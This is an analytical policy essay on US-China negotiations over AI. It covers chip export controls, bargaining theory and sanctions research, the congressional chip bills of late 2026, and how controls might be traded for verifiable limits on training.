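Xi would have had good reasons to meet Trump in Shenzhen even if neither of them cared about AI. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and wanted to present itself as a defender of free trade. The two governments were also planning tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and their truce was due to expire in January. Canceling the meeting would have put all of that at risk. So China's attendance may show only that the rule did less harm than a renewed trade war would have.

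Trump also needed the meeting, because his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something easy. That preference would also explain why their AI agreements are so modest.

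Rare earths also gave China strong leverage in the AI talks. In September the White House was still trying to get Chinese shipments back to what it considered appropriate levels. China may have been willing to talk because it felt secure, in which case neither the controls nor the American lead did much to make it willing.

Trump and Xi also seem to value their personal relationship. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Any benefit from that relationship will end when one of them leaves office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to build something more durable. The promise of a second Geneva round did not survive a change of president, and the AI dialogue has not yet been through one.

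Fear of accidents and attacks gives both governments another reason to talk, whatever happens with chips. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He concluded that American companies must stay ahead, but a government that worries about such attacks also has a reason to want a hotline. If AI incidents become more serious, the two sides may cooperate more even while the controls tighten. A table like the one above would then make the controls look harmless or even helpful to negotiations.

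### What Washington is willing to sign

The United States has itself resisted binding rules on AI. In February 2025 it refused to sign a declaration that China signed at an AI summit in Paris. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

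An agreement can go only as far as the less willing side will accept. Suppose the United States will go no higher than 1 on the scale above, and China would have gone to 3 without the controls. If the controls reduced China's willingness from 3 to 2, the two would still sign an agreement at 1, and nobody could tell from it that China had become less willing. A supporter of the controls could equally suppose that they had raised China's willingness from 1 to 3, and the agreement would again be at 1.

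China regularly calls for international rules on AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, but it has not publicly offered to cap its own training runs or let foreigners inspect its data centers. Since Washington would probably refuse such an offer, Beijing could make one at little risk and embarrass the Americans. The lack of an offer is mild evidence that Chinese leaders don't want limits either, though they may also prefer not to reveal, while they are behind, how much they would concede.

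The next meeting is unlikely to test either government's willingness to negotiate about AI. Trump and Xi plan to see each other again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, where the tariff cuts and the trade truce are the main unfinished business. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that the United States had already stripped down the summit's agenda by July and that officials saw the event partly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

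The AI dialogue itself may be more revealing in early 2027, when data centers abroad must get licenses or stop serving large Chinese customers. If Beijing postponed a session then and cited the chip rule, that would be the clearest evidence yet that the controls were making China less willing to negotiate. The critics' argument would be much harder to defend if Beijing kept to the schedule and shared its testing methods while its companies were losing access to rented chips.

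## Can the controls be traded for an agreement?

The United States could offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted limits on AI that inspectors could check. In 2025, each country suspended a recent export control in return for the other doing the same, but the United States has not publicly offered to give up its main chip restrictions. Such a trade would work only if China wanted the relief and believed it would last, and if the United States were willing to give up part of its lead.

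### Bargaining over the sources of power

In the standard bargaining model, a large shift in power can rule out every deal because the declining state cannot trust the rising state's promises about the future. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux asked why the rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength. In his model in *Bargaining over power* (2011), two states can divide military resources as well as the disputed territory, and each state's share of the resources determines its chance of winning a later war. He proves that the two states then never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been, because the rising state can give up weapons instead of promising not to use them.

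In the earlier example, the rival's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.40 to 0.15, which gave it a reason to attack that no division of the benefits could remove. If the leader sold the rival enough chips to keep its later chance at 0.30, the rival's future loss would drop from 2.25 to 0.9, well below the 1.6 at which deals become impossible.

Governments have bargained over power in this way. Chadefaux describes how Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French foreign minister, kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could monitor them and fine violators. West Germany's economy could still grow, but France would have early warning if West Germany started to rearm. Steel, like compute, has both civilian and military uses, so the coal and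 steel agreement is probably the more useful precedent for AI.

Chadefaux's proof assumes that military resources have no other use, but compute does. When the same resource brings both wealth and power, he finds that bargaining can fail if one side is less patient than the other. The rising state has to make large concessions now and recover them later, and an impatient government may refuse. He conjectures that the most dangerous combination would be a patient autocracy in decline and an impatient democracy on the rise. China and the United States might fit that description if the controls widened the gap quickly, but nobody can observe patience directly.

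Other obstacles would apply to AI. A country cannot hand over its engineers' experience, although Chadefaux thinks such assets matter less than they seem to because they are useless without material resources. A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against others, so China would have to think about India and Japan before it capped its own AI. Concessions can also endanger leaders at home. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that many in the army and on the political right saw as treason.

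### Why adversaries concede so little

Chinese leaders might see an exchange of chips for limits as giving in to sanctions. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) argues that governments are most eager to sanction their adversaries but get the smallest concessions from them. A country that expects many more disputes with the sanctioning government fears that any concession will strengthen its opponent and give it a reputation for backing down. An ally has less to fear, so it gives more weight to the immediate cost of the sanctions.

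*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) compares two cases from the early 1990s. Sanctions cost Iraq about half of its prewar national product, but it stayed in Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out. Israel faced a smaller penalty when the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze the building of new settlements. The cases differ in many other ways, but Drezner also reports strong statistical support for the claim that adversaries concede less than allies. He still expects adversaries to make moderate concessions if sanctions hurt them much more than the sender, and minor ones if sanctions hurt both about equally. China's hold on rare earths moves the United States towards the second situation.

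Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a target willing to give in has a reason to do so before sanctions start, so most successes should come from threats. The main chip controls have been in force for years, and China has not given in. Washington might therefore get more for agreeing not to impose a new control than for lifting an old one. But if China rewards that restraint, Washington has a reason to keep threatening new controls, and Beijing has less reason to believe that any settlement is final.

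Drezner's findings may be too pessimistic about an agreement that limits both countries, because China would not be making a one-sided concession. The findings also concern sanctions tied to a stated political demand, whereas the chip rules include no conditions China could meet to have them lifted. Washington would have to set those conditions before it could use the rules for bargaining.

### Why relief has to be believable

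A penalty gives leverage only if its target can escape it by complying. Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that governments often neglect to provide that escape. South Africa, for example, refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it believed it would still face sanctions over apartheid. Iran accepted nuclear limits in 2015 after the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Iran was an adversary, so its agreement is also an exception to Drezner's pattern.

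The chip controls are more like the sanctions on South Africa. US officials have defended them by citing weapons, surveillance and American leadership, and have separately complained about distillation. If China opened its data centers to inspectors, the US could still withhold chips for any of the other reasons.

Pauly also finds that governments hesitate to make concessions that would reveal new wrongdoing. In the 1990s Iraq tried not to admit more about its weapons programs than it thought its opponents already knew. It stopped cooperating when Saddam Hussein concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. China would also risk revealing wrongdoing if an agreement required it to declare its AI chips, because smugglers probably supplied many of them. An honest list could lead to prosecutions and new blacklistings. The United States could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand not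 to punish past smuggling, though Congress would probably object.

A measure that officials call essential to national security is especially hard to offer in a deal. If they relax it, critics at home can accuse them of trading away the country's security. Chinese officials may conclude that the justification was never sincere, or that a later government will take it seriously again and restore the measure. No agreement would let the United States relax controls meant to keep the largest possible lead without abandoning that purpose, but controls with a narrower purpose are easier to trade. The November 2026 rule, for example, is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. If an agreement capped that training and inspectors could check the cap, the United States could relax the rule and still pursue its purpose.

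American power adds to the difficulty. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, and that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. They support this with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imagined dispute with China, so it is only indirect evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to an American promise.

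The record of American promises is more relevant to those leaders. President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, three years after it was reached, and IGCC's *Between Power and Promise* cites this as an example of how changes of administration undermine trust in later agreements. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that sanctions would become less useful against nuclear programs if the United States could not offer meaningful relief. The United States has since bombed Iranian nuclear sites. American chip policy has been even less stable, with reversals on the H20 and on remote access within a single presidential term.

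### What Washington could take back

The United States cannot recall chips it has sold, but it can stop later shipments, stop the servicing of chipmaking machines and cut off access to rented compute. Concessions that are easy to withdraw protect the United States if China cheats, but they are worth less to China for the same reason.

| Form of relief | Can the United States withdraw it? | What China has to fear | What the United States has to fear |
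|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Only future shipments | Little, once the chips arrive | China keeps the chips and breaks the deal |
| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Yes, though the machines may run for a while | Factories that depend on foreign engineers | China learns to do the work itself |
| Rented compute abroad | Yes, almost at once | A sudden cutoff in the middle of a project | China keeps the models it has already trained |

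Suppose China values the relief at 10 and its loss from accepting the limits at 7, and it cannot recover that loss if the United States breaks its word. If Washington can withdraw all the relief before China benefits, China should accept only if it thinks the United States is more than 70 percent likely to keep its promise. If chips worth 4 of the 10 arrive at the start, the threshold falls to 50 percent. But China could then break the agreement and keep those chips, so the United States has to trust China more.

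Smaller exchanges would help with this. The United States could release chips in batches, each after a successful inspection, so that neither side had much at risk at any time. Nobody could take back chips already delivered, but chips become outdated, so a Chinese company that wanted to keep up would still need the next batch. This protection would weaken as China's own chips improved.

*Ending Economic Sanctions in the Shadow of Bargaining Problems* (Cilizoglu, 2023) tested a similar idea with a formal model and data on past sanctions. Governments are more likely to end sanctions when they can detect whether the target is complying, but only if the target finds the promised relief attractive. A target that can offset the damage from sanctions has little reason to negotiate. China's rejection of most of the H200s it could have bought suggests that offering more chips of that kind would win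 few concessions. Access to chipmaking machines might be worth more to Beijing because it would help China build its own industry, but for the same reason, it is the riskiest thing Washington could offer.

Location tracking could help the United States detect cheating, since inspectors would know where the imported chips were supposed to be. But Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about tracking in the H20, so China might refuse to buy chips that include it. A tracking system that both governments could examine might reduce China's suspicion, but it would reveal less if China could also tamper with it.

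The United States has only recently been able to offer access to rented compute, because it did not systematically restrict it until November. This access matters to Chinese companies. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that one supplier had sent over $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they served ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers. But China would see restored access as getting back something it had just lost, and might not be willing to make concessions for it.

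### What Congress would allow

By early December 2026, Congress was close to restricting what a president could offer. Lawmakers planned to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott supported the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to add them to the defense bill, which still had to pass.

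Faisal describes what the bills would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

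The House has also passed a separate bill on remote access, according to the Associated Press.

If the AI Overwatch Act passes, no president will be able to offer China Blackwell chips until at least mid-2028. The 30-day review would also make smaller offers less certain, but a license that survived it might make relief more believable by showing Beijing that Congress was unlikely to block the deal. Pauly counts a law that limited congressional review of sanctions relief among the steps that made the Iran deal possible. A license that passed review would still not bind the next president, who could stop approving licenses.

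The servicing rule in the MATCH Act leaves more room for bargaining because negotiators replaced an outright ban with a requirement for permission, which an administration can grant in stages. The Netherlands and Japan would still have to cooperate, and China would want to know whether they would keep servicing the machines if Washington reversed its decision.

A president who wanted to ease the controls would face opposition from both parties. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, jointly calling for the AI Overwatch Act. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September summit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The industry group that represents Nvidia opposed the bills, arguing that they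 could make American companies less competitive. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House kept a similar measure out of the defense bill.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported Beijing's objections in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures in the defense bill. If Congress passes the measures, Chinese negotiators will have to judge whether the US officials they meet can deliver what they promise.

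### Should the controls be for sale?

People who want to keep the controls out of negotiations argue that relief would shrink the lead that gives China a reason to bargain with the United States. If an agreement collapsed, China would still have the chips it had received and could use them to design better models and chips. Trading relief might also encourage China to find new ways to hurt the United States. After Washington suspended the affiliates rule in 2025, Beijing had reason to think that a threat to rare-earth supplies could get export controls removed.

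This argument is strongest for chipmaking machines, which would permanently improve China's ability to produce chips, and weaker for a limited number of chips. If easing the controls shifted five percent of the world's compute from the United States to China, the United States would still have about four and a half times as much as China, down from seven. Such a shift could still matter a great deal for the US lead in models, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

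Supporters of calibrated relief would release chips in proportion to the limits on AI that inspectors had verified. The Chips for Peace proposal similarly uses access to chips as a reward. This approach lets the United States stop before it has given away much and gives China a reason to keep complying. Supporters can cite Cilizoglu's findings on detection, but those come from other kinds of sanctions. Nobody has tested whether a government would accept limits on AI in return for chips.

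Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the controls are valuable enough to trade for an agreement. Smugglers get around them, and Chinese developers have learned to do more with less compute. The article adds that a country's success in AI depends increasingly on how widely it uses models, including small ones that do not need the best chips. It recommends combining chip controls with thresholds on training compute, limits on who can use powerful models and checks on cloud customers, all coordinated with allies.

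These are good reasons to expect the controls to lose value, but they do not show that China would concede nothing for relief now. The article mainly covers whether controls can hold back Chinese AI, with little on what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. Sellers in China were still asking very high prices for H200s in October. Wide use of AI also takes a lot of compute, so chips could become more valuable to China as diffusion grows in importance. If Chatham House is right that the controls are losing value, that is an argument for trading them soon.

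### Which controls would frighten China least?

The United States could also try to reassure China by sharing the benefits of AI or by holding back voluntarily. But as long as it keeps export controls, their design will affect what Chinese leaders expect to happen next.

| Choice of design | Likely effect on China's fears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed ceiling instead of one that tightens | Lower, because China can plan around it | Argued from bargaining theory |
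| Narrow military aims instead of general denial | Lower, if China can show that it is complying | Argued for chips, with support from cases of separate demands |
| Published conditions for relief instead of none | Lower, if China believes them | Shown in some sanctions cases, untested for chips |

Under a fixed ceiling, the rival would still fall further behind as the leader's chips improved. Suppose the leader's best chip doubles in speed every two years, and the rival may at first buy chips half as fast. If the ceiling never moves, after six years the leader's best chip will be 16 times as fast as the best the rival can buy. If the leader also halves the ceiling every two years, the ratio will be 128. Only a ceiling that rises in step with the leader's chips would keep the ratio at two. The rival should therefore fear a rising ceiling least, because it would not expect to fall further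 behind. Supporters of a growing lead would reject a rising ceiling because the controls would no longer widen the leader's advantage.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 combines both approaches, with a fixed limit on performance and a limit on volume that rises with sales to American customers. The 18-month ban in the AI Overwatch Act could work like a delayed ceiling if Congress let it expire, since Blackwell chips would no longer be the newest by then. But the ban is for "at least" 18 months, so China has no assurance that Congress would let it expire.

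Controls with a narrow military aim would let China grow richer through AI without giving up its ambitions. They would also give it something specific to prove, such as that a data center had no military customers. The cases of Iran and South Africa support keeping demands separate, though neither involved a technology with so many civilian uses. If inspectors could not tell a military project from a commercial one, narrow controls would reassure China mainly because they let more chips through.

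Evidence from past sanctions most strongly supports publishing the conditions for easing the controls. GIGA, a German research institute, recommends easing pressure gradually as the target meets clear and feasible milestones. It also notes that expiry dates and precise terms for ending sanctions force governments to review whether the sanctions still serve a purpose. The United States could, for example, announce that it would license a set number of chips each year as long as inspectors confirmed that no Chinese training run exceeded an agreed size. China might reject the offer, but it would at least know what the controls were for, and a later administration that withdrew the offer after China had complied would have to do so publicly.
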